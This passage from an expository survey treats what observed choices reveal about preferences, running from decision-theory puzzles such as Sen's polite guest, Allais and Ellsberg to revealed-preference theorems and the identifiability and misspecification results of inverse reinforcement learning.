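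They test the redescription by developing it with the tools of decision theory, which they call a theoretical expansion. For Sen's polite guest, who takes the medium slice when offered three but the small one when offered two, they use a model by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura. The model first removes the slices that politeness forbids and then applies a consistency condition to the rest. This expansion is complete and connected to a wider theory, but the condition still holds only trivially, because the medium slice is forbidden when it is the larger of two and so the condition does not apply to it.

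This failing is less serious than making no testable predictions. If the host replaced the large slice with an enormous one, the same two slices would remain permissible, so the model predicts that the guest would still take the medium one. It would be wrong if he didn't, whereas a model that treated the same slice on different menus as different options could fit any choice he made.

The check is harder on redescriptions that appeal to regret. In a problem devised by the French economist Allais, someone draws one of 100 numbered balls. The four gambles pay these amounts, in millions of francs:

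| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B and D over C. A and B both pay 100 on balls 12–100, and replacing that 100 with 0 turns them into C and D. According to Savage's sure-thing principle, changing a payment that two options share should not reverse a preference between them. A defender of the principle can say that the 0 under B differs from the 0 under D because it comes with regret at having passed up a certain 100.

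Baccelli and Mongin object that a regretful person would also regret choosing A if one of the first ten balls came up, since B would have paid 500. Once the theorist includes all such regrets, A and B differ in the same way as C and D. Someone who minimises her greatest possible regret will then choose A and C, or B and D, but not the pair that Allais recommended.

Disappointment instead depends on how a result compares with what the same gamble led the person to expect. B pays 139 on average and D pays 50, so winning nothing is more disappointing under B. A theory of disappointment can produce Allais's choices, but it violates the sure-thing principle. Neither feeling lets the defender explain the choices while keeping the principle.

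The most successful case is an urn described by Daniel Ellsberg. It holds one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. Ellsberg prefers betting on red to betting on black, but prefers betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", and no single set of probabilities fits both preferences. Theorists can separate uncertainty about the urn's contents from uncertainty about which ball comes out, and apply expected utility to each. For suitable values, this produces Ellsberg's choices. However, it redescribes the states and the bets but not the outcomes, and the overall formula is no longer ordinary expected utility. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that the paradoxes have no easy solution. A theorist eventually has to defend either the axiom or the choices that violate it.

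### Maurice in Jeffrey's theory

So far, "home" has counted as either one option or two. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory it can be both, because people have preferences among propositions, and "I stay at home" is true whether or not staying is cowardly. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities.

Let p be the probability that staying at home is not cowardly, given that Maurice stays. With the scores already used, the desirability of plain "home" is

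p × 3 + (1 − p) × 0 = 3p

Rome scores 2 and mountaineering 1. Home scores 1.5 at p = 0.5, which ranks it between them, and 2.7 at p = 0.9, which ranks it first. It overtakes mountaineering when p exceeds one third and Rome when p exceeds two thirds. For any fixed p, the ranking is transitive.

The sizes of the scores now matter. With the other numbers that fitted his choices, 100, 7, 6 and −40, plain "home" has a desirability of 30 at p = 0.5 and ranks well above Rome. An observer therefore cannot work out from his three choices where plain "home" ranks.

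Mamou considers the objection that Jeffrey's theory solves the emptiness problem. The theory gives a proposition the same desirability however we divide it up, so splitting "home" should change nothing, and Maurice would either rank the three plain propositions transitively or be irrational. Mamou replies that Maurice was never choosing plain "home". When the mountains are also on offer, he understands the home option as "stay at home and be a coward". Taking an offer at face value may be part of understanding it, but Mamou does not think rationality requires it.

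In the formula, p is 1 when Rome is the alternative, because Maurice knows that staying at home is not cowardly, and home scores 3. When the mountains are the alternative, p is 0 and home scores 0. He makes the two choices with different information about what staying at home involves, so an observer cannot infer from them a ranking for any single p. The observer could try asking him to choose between home and Rome before he learns whether a friend will also invite him mountaineering. This may not work either, because he might also think it cowardly to commit to staying at home whatever the friend offers.

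Herb can reason the same way, treating "Fiat beside Volkswagen" and "Fiat beside Renault" as two ways of buying a Fiat. Jeffrey's theory requires plain "Fiat" to rank between them if he considers both possible, but it does not specify which features of a purchase he may care about.

### Preferences as mental states or as patterns of choice

Much of this dispute depends on what a preference is. Mentalists hold that preferring A to B is a state of mind, such as judging A better all things considered. Behaviourists about preference hold that it is just choosing A over B, or being disposed to do so. Many philosophers are mentalists because they want decision theory to explain choices by citing the chooser's reasons.

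Johanna Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that even people with this aim should adopt the behavioural reading. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for a meeting on the second day. A decision theorist who lists only "coffee" and "tea" as outcomes cannot find a consistent strict preference that fits both choices. The theorist has to include the caffeine and the meeting in the outcomes, and probably also whether the milk is running low and whether Thoma is late.

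The flatmate appeals to simple attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee, while the theorist's model contains preferences between long, detailed outcomes. Thoma sees little reason to think that people generally form attitudes to such outcomes. People often choose from habit, and decision theory also fits some behaviour of rats and pigeons. She therefore treats the detailed preferences as a summary of choices, from which an observer can try to work out the simpler attitudes.

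On the mentalist reading, there can be a fact about whether Maurice distinguishes two ways of staying at home, so an observer who treats them as separate options can be wrong about him. It also makes sense to ask Maurice, as Dreier does, about comparisons he will never face. But the observer must then assume that Maurice has attitudes to those comparisons, and Thoma's argument gives some reason to doubt that he does.

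If preferences are only patterns of choice, the observer cannot use Dreier's test. The observer instead picks a description for its usefulness, above all in predicting what Maurice will do next. Limits on redescription then matter more, but they no longer have to specify what Maurice may rationally want. A Humean can therefore accept them as rules for building models, though they would not give her a standard for judging Maurice.

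Even the behavioural reading has to refer to the chooser's mental states. Thoma accepts that the options must be described consistently with what the chooser believes or perceives, because otherwise every change of belief would look like an inconsistency. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, doubts that such a condition is enough. Suppose you know that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but you are wrong about which is which, and you pick up the petrol. The descriptions "taking a cup of water" and "taking a cup of petrol" seem consistent with your beliefs about your options, yet you do not prefer petrol.

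Schwarz also argues that the economists' method fails if the observer doesn't assume in advance what people care about. Someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana may want to leave the banana for a friend, or may like taking whatever is on the left. She may also care that it is a Monday afternoon in Paris. If the description includes everything she might care about, the same option never occurs twice. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about bundles of goods. Schwarz thinks this assumption often misrepresents people's values, but he knows of no good solution.

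Options are also harder to describe when the person is uncertain. If the apple might be made of wax, "taking an apple" is the wrong description of their choice, and "taking the thing that looks like an apple" is better. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, requires that options contain no information the person is unsure of, but enough to distinguish every available act from the others. These requirements often conflict, so a theory of representation of the kind Mamou wants would have to cover what people believe as well as what they care about.

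None of this settles whether utilities are more than a way of representing preferences, since a mentalist can believe that Maurice really has preferences and still treat utilities as only a representation of them. The usual support for this view is a representation theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility. The theorem does not show that utilities explain her choices. Maurice's ranking fits two sets of scores that give different values to plain "home". His preferences among gambles could decide between the two sets, but only if he values gambles by their expected utility, and people who choose as Allais recommended do not.

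## What theorems say about orderings recovered from framed choices

Choice theorists mostly start with options that somebody has already described, as Mamou's second stage does. They then prove what a record of choices can establish about an ordering of those options. The classical theorem covers choices that vary only with the menu. Later theorems let the frame vary too, and show how much of an ordering an observer can still recover.

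### The weak axiom and the last apple

The weak axiom of revealed preference is the standard test of whether a single ordering explains someone's choices. Someone who takes A from a menu that also contains B violates the axiom if she ever takes B from a menu that contains A, unless she would have been just as willing to take A from that menu. Rubinstein and Salant note that, for someone who always chooses exactly one option, the axiom is equivalent to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that Sen's polite cake-eater violates.

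In 1959 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that choices from all finite menus satisfy the axiom exactly when a complete and transitive ordering explains them. Sen later showed that menus of two and three options are enough. Suppose there are no ties, and a person takes A over B and B over C. When she is offered all three, she cannot take B, because she took A over B, or C, because she took B over C. So she takes A, and the axiom then requires her to take A over C as well.

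Menus of three are essential here because the axiom applies only to menus that share at least two options. Any two of Maurice's three pairs share only one, so his circular choices do not violate it. He violates it once he chooses from home, Rome and mountaineering together, because whichever he takes, he has already turned it down for one of the others. Few real records include choices from every pair and every triple, which for 20 options means 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

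Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can apply this kind of test to choices alone. In his example, a dinner guest would like the last apple in a fruit basket but takes nothing, because taking the last one would be bad manners. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Call having nothing x, the first apple y and the second apple z. She chooses x from a menu of x and y, but y from a menu of x, y and z. This violates the weak axiom, although she follows one sensible rule throughout.

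Choices cannot contradict each other directly, as statements can. The guest's choices conflict only if the observer takes the first to mean that having nothing is better than having the apple, and the second to mean the opposite. If she cared only about fruit, that reading would be right and she would be inconsistent. Since she cares about manners, taking an apple both times would satisfy the axiom but fail her own standard. Sen concludes that an observer cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

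Weakening the axiom does not avoid this problem. Rubinstein and Salant describe people who first discard every option dominated by another on the menu, then choose the best of the rest. Someone booking a hotel might first drop any that has fewer stars and a higher price than another. Such people can violate the weak axiom, but their choices satisfy a condition called exclusion consistency, which means that if adding D to a menu makes someone switch from A to a third option, they never choose A from any menu containing D. An observer can use choices that meet this condition to construct a dominance relation and a ranking that together reproduce those choices.

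Sen's guest fails this test too. Adding the second apple makes her switch from nothing to the first apple, so to pass, she must never choose nothing when the second apple is available. But she would choose nothing if the second apple were the only one in the basket. An observer who picks a test has already assumed something about how the person decides, which supports Sen's point.

### Choices that depend on a frame

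In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) make the frame part of the data, writing c(A, f) for the option a person takes from menu A under frame f. The frame might be the order of names on a ballot, a retailer's default option, or the time available for deciding. They warn that not everything one can write as f is a frame. One could write a matchmaker's choice of a man for a particular woman as c(A, f), with the woman as f, but the same man matched with a different woman is a different outcome.

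Suppose a canteen serves soup, pie and salad, and lists soup either first or last. A diner chooses as follows:

| Available dishes | Soup listed first | Soup listed last |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, pie | Soup | Pie |
| Soup, salad | Soup | Salad |
| Pie, salad | Pie | Pie |
| All three | Soup | Pie |

A diner chooses by the ranking soup, pie, salad when soup is listed first, and by the ranking pie, salad, soup when it is listed last. An observer who couldn't see the order in which dishes were listed would know only which ones she sometimes chooses from each menu. Salant and Rubinstein ask when a ranking explains such a record, meaning that she sometimes chooses a dish exactly when nothing else on the menu ranks above it.

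They prove that two conditions guarantee a transitive ranking. First, the person must follow some ordering under each frame. Second, if she takes x from menu A under one frame and from menu B under another, she must also take x from the two menus combined under some frame. The ranking then places x above y whenever she takes x over y under every frame. The diner meets both conditions, and her ranking places pie above salad but does not rank soup against either.

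A complete ranking requires a stronger version of the second condition. If she takes x from A under some frame and y from B under some frame, and A also contains y, then she must take x from the combined menu under some frame. The diner violates this condition. She sometimes takes salad from soup and salad, and sometimes takes soup from soup and pie, but she never takes salad from all three. So the observer cannot treat her unranked pairs as ties. If soup tied with both pie and salad, then pie and salad would also have to tie, but she always takes pie over salad.

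Some simple behaviour fails even the weaker condition. Salant and Rubinstein imagine someone who ranks x above y and y above z. He takes the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood, so he sometimes takes each option from any pair. He never takes y when all three are available, so some option should rank above y, but his choices from pairs don't show which one.

Even when a ranking exists, it may not be a ranking of what the person likes. Suppose someone considers only the first few options that catch her attention and chooses the one she likes best among them. If the observer ignores how many she considered, the resulting ranking places a above b only when a both catches her attention sooner and pleases her more. Attention and liking affect this ranking in the same way, so the observer can't use it to tell them apart. If the observer also records the number, the person's choices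 from pairs reveal what she notices first when she considers one option and what she prefers when she considers both. This is a good reason to record frames even after deciding that they are irrelevant to the options' worth.

### A ranking that never overrules a choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) look for a way to judge whether a change makes someone better off without guessing at her aims. They rank x above y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu and whatever the frame. For the diner, only pie P* salad holds. When someone follows an ordering under each frame, and every menu occurs under every frame, P* contains exactly the rankings that hold under every frame.

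P* has no cycles, however erratic the person is. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, and she had to choose from a menu of all three. She never takes an option when one ranked above it is available, so C would rule out A, A would rule out B, and B would rule out C, leaving her nothing to choose. The same argument rules out cycles of any length, provided the observer knows what she takes from every finite menu under at least one frame.

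Maurice's case shows why the last condition matters. His choices between pairs of options would, on their own, make P* cyclic. But he goes to Rome when all three options are available, so P* leaves Rome and home unranked. It still ranks Rome above mountaineering and mountaineering above home. Bernheim and Rangel use an abstract example with this structure to show that P* need not be transitive. They think the absence of cycles is enough for judging welfare, because every finite menu then contains at least one option that nothing else on it outranks.

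They also prove that no other ranking can order more pairs of options than P* without overruling some of the person's choices. A ranking overrules a choice if it places x above y and she took y when x was available. A ranking that overrules no choices can therefore place x above y only if she never takes y when x is available, and P* already places x above y in every such case.

However, P* cannot answer some questions that people would like answered. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but buys no jam when there are thirty. Buying no jam may be best for him, since he chose that from the full range, or strawberry may be best, since he chose it when the decision was manageable. P* leaves the two options unranked, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that his choices support both judgements.

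*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) keeps transitivity by using two relations. One records what a person chooses from each pair, and may contain circles. The other is a core of rankings that she finds easy, which is transitive but may be incomplete. The model requires that if she chooses A over B, and easily ranks B above C, she also chooses A over C. Suppose that Maurice easily ranked Rome above mountaineering. Since he chooses home over Rome, he would have to choose home over mountaineering, but he does the opposite. The same reasoning excludes his other two rankings, so his core ranks none of the three options against each other. The model then allows him to choose any of them when all three are available. P* ranks two of his three pairs, but only because it uses his choice from all three.

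### Explaining choices with several orderings

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, keep complete orderings but allow a person to have more than one. A set of orderings explains her choices if, on every menu, the option she takes is the best one according to at least one of them. With no limit on their number, orderings can explain any choices, just as unrestricted redescription can. For N options, N orderings with a different option at the top of each are enough. Kalai and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number that works, and regard an explanation as less meaningful the more orderings it needs.

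They prove that N − 1 orderings always suffice. Pick any option b that she does not take from the full set. For each other option a, write down an ordering with a first and b second. If she takes some a from a menu, the ordering with a first explains it. If she takes b, the menu must lack some option, because she does not take b from the full set. The ordering with that missing option first explains the choice, since b ranks highest among the options that remain.

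For three options this means that two orderings can explain all 24 choice functions. Maurice takes Rome from the full set, so b can be home or mountaineering. The choice of mountaineering gives these two orderings:

- Rome, mountaineering, home
- home, mountaineering, Rome

These two orderings match Maurice's own account. He uses the first when the mountains are available and the second when they are not. But if b is home, the two orderings are Rome over home over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home over Rome, which fit his choices equally well. The theorem gives the observer no reason to prefer the pair that Maurice would recognise.

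Kalai and colleagues also show that the proportion of choice functions that fewer than N − 1 orderings can explain shrinks to zero as the number of options, N, grows. So finding that two orderings account for someone's choices among many options would be informative. Two orderings account for the choices of the diner in the strange restaurant, who uses one when frog's legs are on the menu and another when they are not.

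Simple behaviour can still require many orderings. Someone who always chooses the second-cheapest of N wines needs log₂ N orderings, rounded up, which is five for a list of 32. A voter who always picks the median of N candidates needs more than N − 6√N and at most N − √N + 1, which is somewhere between 41 and 91 orderings for 100 candidates. A single ranking of positions explains the voter's choices perfectly, so changing the description can be far simpler than adding orderings.

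Kalai and colleagues accept Sen's argument. If the observer knows that a guest worries about looking greedy, they would include greed in the description of the slices instead of counting orderings. They recommend counting orderings only when the observer knows nothing beyond the choices. Statistical tests can treat the ordering behind each choice as a random draw, and experimenters have applied such tests to people whose choices vary between occasions.

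### Frames in the choices of a population

An observer often knows only the share of customers who bought each product. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) ask whether such shares could come from a population of buyers who each maximise utility, when a shop highlights some of its products. The shop always stocks the same products but can attach a "best-seller" banner to any of them. Each buyer chooses the product worth most to her, where product x is worth u(x) without a banner and u(x) + v(x) with one, and v(x) is never negative.

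For a single buyer, the model has one testable condition. If the shop removes the banner from a product she did not buy, she must still buy the same product. Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that a buyer fits the model exactly when she meets this condition, provided the observer has seen every arrangement with up to three banners.

The model is a limited form of redescription. It splits each product into two options, one with a banner and one without, and ranks them all in a single ordering. These labels recur across menus, unlike a label that names the whole menu, so the buyer's choices can contradict the model. With two products there are four arrangements of banners and 16 possible patterns of choice, of which six fit the model. If banners made no difference, only two patterns would fit, and if the observer labelled each product with the whole arrangement, all 16 would. Much of the model's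 restriction comes from the assumption that a banner never makes a product less attractive. Without it, 14 of the 16 patterns would fit.

For a population, Cheung and Masatlioglu give an example with three products. Product *a* has 70% of the market when nothing has a banner, 45% when only *b* or only *c* has one, and 10% when both do. Each banner on its own therefore draws 25 points' worth of buyers away from *a*. Anyone who stays with *a* in both single-banner cases must value it above both highlighted rivals, so they would also stay when both have banners. At most 50 points' worth of buyers can therefore leave, and *a* should keep at least 20% of the market rather than 10%. No population of such buyers could produce these shares.

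If ρ(a, F) is the share who buy a when the products in F have banners, the condition that fails is:

ρ(a, ∅) − ρ(a, {b}) − ρ(a, {c}) + ρ(a, {b, c}) ≥ 0

Here the left side is 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.10. A similar condition applies when a has a banner. If a's market share is 80% when only a has a banner, 65% when either rival also has one, and 40% when both do, the sum is again −0.10.

The full test uses alternating sums like these for every product and every arrangement of banners, including arrangements where the product itself has a banner. Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that the shares fit the model if and only if none of the sums is negative. An observer needs data on every arrangement to confirm that the shares fit, but the four shares in the first example are enough to refute the model, even if the shop sells other products. Passing the test does not generally identify the mix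 of buyers, because different mixes can produce the same shares. A failure does not show which assumption is wrong. Buyers may have no ordering, or two banners together may change how they see a product without a banner.

### What each choice of description costs

All these theorems take the line between option and frame as given, and the results depend heavily on where the observer draws it. The canteen has three dishes and two ways of listing them. A diner could respond to each list in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 possible patterns of choice. The number that an observer can explain depends on what counts as an option:

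| What the observer assumes | Patterns that fit | What the observer learns |
|---|---:|---|
| Three plain dishes and one ordering | 6 | A complete ranking of the dishes |
| Each dish counts as a different option under each list | 36 | One ranking per list, with no comparison between lists |
| Each dish counts as a different option on each menu and list | 576 | Nothing about any new menu |
| Three plain dishes, ranked by P* | 576 | A ranking of anywhere from none to all three pairs |

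The third row shows the emptiness problem, which Bernheim and Rangel also recognise. P* avoids it by keeping the dishes plain, but it also fits every pattern, so no choice can refute the claim that she has such a ranking. A new choice can refute only a particular ranking within P*. As the observer sees more frames, P* can lose rankings but never gain any. In the extreme case where each frame produced a random ordering, two frames would agree on half of all pairs on average, and five frames would all agree on one pair in 16.

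The observer can recover some rankings by discarding choices made under frames that seem to mislead people. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, but they want a separate justification. If the observer discards what the diner chose when soup came last, her ranking is soup, pie, salad. If he discards what she chose when soup came first, it is pie, salad, soup. He cannot tell from her choices which list misled her. Bernheim and Rangel make the same point about someone who prefers one option a day in advance and another at the moment of choosing. Some people trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, and others trust the later one because the person fully appreciates the reward only then.

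Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating the option from the frame by asking which features would remain if somebody else made the decision. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which the person chooses does not carry over, so they treat it as part of the frame. By this test, the quality of the kitchen in the strange restaurant belongs to the option. Maurice's cowardice belongs to the frame, because if a planner kept him at home he would not have refused anything. The manners of Sen's guest also belong to the frame, because a host who handed her the last apple would spare her the rudeness of taking it. P* then leaves the apple and nothing unranked, so the host cannot use it to decide whether to give her the apple, even though he can be fairly sure she would enjoy it. Bernheim and Rangel present this test as one natural way to separate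 option from frame, and their method works equally well with others.

Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, object to treating the chooser's state of mind as irrelevant to welfare. In their example, a man gets 1 from drinking and 0 from not drinking, plus 0 from being sober or −2 from being drunk. He decides as if his state were fixed, so drinking comes out better by 1 whether he is drunk or sober. He therefore always drinks and ends up with −1, when he could have had 0 by not drinking.

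The drinker's choices satisfy the weak axiom, and P* places drinking above not drinking. Redescribing the options as "drink and be drunk" and "abstain and stay sober" does not help, because he still chooses the first. Dalton and Ghosal show that their ranking agrees with P* when people who ignore effects such as drunkenness would choose exactly as they would if they took them into account. This is not typical. They also give conditions under which an observer can detect the mistake from choices alone, but the observer has to see the person choose in two different situations.

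## What theorems say about rewards recovered from behaviour

The diner in the canteen makes one choice and gets a meal, but much behaviour is a long series of steps, many of which matter only for what they lead to. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer an agent's preferences from such behaviour by looking for a reward function that would explain its actions.

In the usual model, the agent takes an action a in each state s, moves to a next state s′ that may depend on chance, and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t times its value, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in each state. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

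Somebody has to describe the states in advance, as with options. If each state included the agent's whole history, no state would occur twice in one run, and the observer could explain any run by assuming that each step the agent took was rewarded.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed the problem that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but this doesn't show that the other reward functions are wrong.

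A year earlier, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described a less obvious ambiguity, potential shaping. Take a reward function R₁, give every state s any number Φ(s), with zero for states where the run ends, and define a second reward function:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that R₁ and R₂ always have the same optimal policies. Suppose Anna can walk straight to work or go through the park, and that γ is 0.5. The table gives two reward functions for her walk. The second comes from the first by setting Φ to 10 for the park and 0 for home and work.

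| Step or route | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Home to work | 2 | 2 |
| Home to park | 0 | 5 |
| Park to work | 6 | −4 |
| Total for the direct route | 2 | 2 |
| Total for the park route | 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 |

Anna goes through the park on either account. On the first, she gets nothing from reaching the park and a lot from arriving at work that way. On the second, she enjoys reaching the park and dislikes leaving it. Whatever the potential adds when she enters a state is subtracted when she leaves, so the two totals for a route differ only by the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every route.

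Behaviour also leaves rewards ambiguous when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose Anna's bus is late half the time, and her reward is 4 when it is punctual and 0 when it is late, an average of 2. She would behave the same way if her reward were −6 for a punctual bus and 10 for a late one, because that also averages 2 and she cannot choose which bus turns up. If the service improves so that 90% of buses are punctual, her average reward is 3.6 under the first reward function and −4.4 under the second. An observer who had settled on the second would expect her to stop taking the bus.

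*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. If an action's consequences have different probabilities in the setting where the observer learned the reward and the setting where he uses it, then for any value, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new setting. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If a bus ride had to earn the same reward whether or not it was punctual, this ambiguity would disappear, but only because the observer had decided that punctual and late rides were the same option. A safer remedy is to watch Anna under several timetables.

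### What each kind of data fixes

Skalse and colleagues work out, for various kinds of data, what would remain uncertain about the reward if the observer had unlimited data and knew exactly how it arose. In the table, "noisy" means the person follows a rule like the Bradley–Terry model, where a larger difference in value makes a mistake less likely.

| Unlimited data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
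| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Noisy behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward between chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with one value of Φ for all starting states, and the rewards for steps no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Only the rewards for steps that can never happen |
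| Noiseless comparisons of parts of runs | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and signs |

The last two rows show that, surprisingly, people who make mistakes reveal more about their preferences than people who never do, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are. If someone picks Rome over mountaineering 73% of the time, the gap in reward is 1 under the Bradley–Terry model. If they always pick Rome, we learn only that they prefer it.

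*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the size of the gap between rewards matters. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. A person who compares the outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the win is 9 or 11. But the risk is worth taking only if the win is more than 10, so an observer can't work out from these comparisons which action the person should take.

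Noise in choices helps an observer infer rewards only if the observer knows the form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on this assumption. If mistakes also come from tiredness or careless reading, choosing an option 73% of the time no longer corresponds to a reward gap of 1.

The remaining uncertainty is often harmless. An observer who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment does not need to know which of Anna's two reward functions is right. Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study are sufficient for this purpose, but noiseless comparisons are not when the environment involves chance.

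### Separating the reward from the way the agent pursues it

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to work out both the planner and the reward.

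The first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. More observation cannot help, because the observer already knows everything the agent would do.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. They then describe three explanations that fit any policy:

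- The planner always produces this policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.

The second is the trick that proved the emptiness claim for labelled options.

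We learn nothing about the agent from any of these three explanations, but all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any program that writes out a correct planner and reward needs only a few more lines to write out the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy, and each of these three consists of that description plus a few lines.

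Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If Maurice goes mountaineering instead of staying at home, he may prefer the mountains and be good at getting what he wants, or he may prefer home and reliably do the opposite of what he wants. A programmer can turn one explanation into the other by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. Rubinstein and Salant's man with the faulty "operating system", who always does what makes him least happy, fits the second explanation.

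Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the three above. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, including over Allais's gambles. If the conjecture were false, the reasonable explanation would be about as simple as the useless ones, and a preference for simplicity would still not identify it.

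The theorems don't hold for every programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation takes one character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, have short programs. This requirement seems fair, since a designer would have to know the right explanation already to build it into the language.

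They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which cannot be learned from observing behaviour. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Sen similarly thought that nobody could test whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices.

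### When the model of the chooser is wrong

In practice, researchers pick a planner and hope it is close enough to the agent's real one. They may assume that the agent is optimal, or that it is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that its probability of taking an action rises exponentially with the action's value. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask how far the agent can depart from the assumed planner before researchers infer the wrong reward.

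If the observer assumes that the person acts optimally, any departure from that assumption can lead him to infer a reward function with the wrong optimal policies. If he assumes the Boltzmann model instead, he will still get the optimal policies right as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often, even if the exact frequencies differ from the model's. But to rank all policies correctly, he can be wrong only about how noisy the person is. He may need the full ranking if the best policy turns out to be unavailable.

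Someone inferring a reward from behaviour also has to know the discount rate and the probabilities of each action's consequences. If he gets either wrong, none of the usual models of behaviour guarantees that the inferred reward will have even the right optimal policies. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate guessed that small errors of this kind would do little harm.

Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found no such guarantee. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where one ranking reverses the other. They prove that however small the error in the discount rate, no bound holds on the distance between the true reward and the inferred one below 0.5, a distance they regard as very large. The same is true of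 errors about an action's consequences.

Potential shaping helps to explain why. If Anna's park has a potential of 1,000 instead of 10, going from home to the park is worth 500 and going from the park to work is worth −994. With γ at 0.5, the park route still totals 500 − 0.5 × 994 = 3, so she still takes it. An observer who believes that γ is 0.51 calculates 500 − 0.51 × 994 ≈ −7 and expects her to walk straight to work. When she goes through the park, he rejects her true reward function. A smaller error about γ would need a larger potential to mislead him, but a large enough one always exists.

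Small errors about the behaviour itself can be just as damaging. Someone who slightly prefers A might choose it 50.1% of the time, and someone who slightly prefers B might choose A 49.9% of the time. Their behaviour is almost the same although their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model.

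These are worst cases. Hardly anyone values a walk in the park at 500 and leaving it at −994, and an observer who could rule out such rewards might be much safer. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the possible reward functions, but point out that the true one must be among those that remain. They also cite Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who found that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic in some cases. An observer of the man in the strange restaurant would make this mistake if they did not know that snails were on the menu.

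### Summed reward and regret

Comparisons avoid some of these difficulties because the observer asks a person to judge behaviour instead of watching her act. But the observer still needs a model of how she judges. Researchers have usually assumed that people prefer whichever of two short clips of a robot or a game has the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues think this assumption leaves out something people care about.

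Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a person who judged them by total reward would be indifferent. Most people would presumably prefer the clip in which the agent moves towards the goal.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If nothing is left to chance, the regret of a clip is:

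best total possible from the start − (rewards in the clip + best total possible from the end)

The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, since the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

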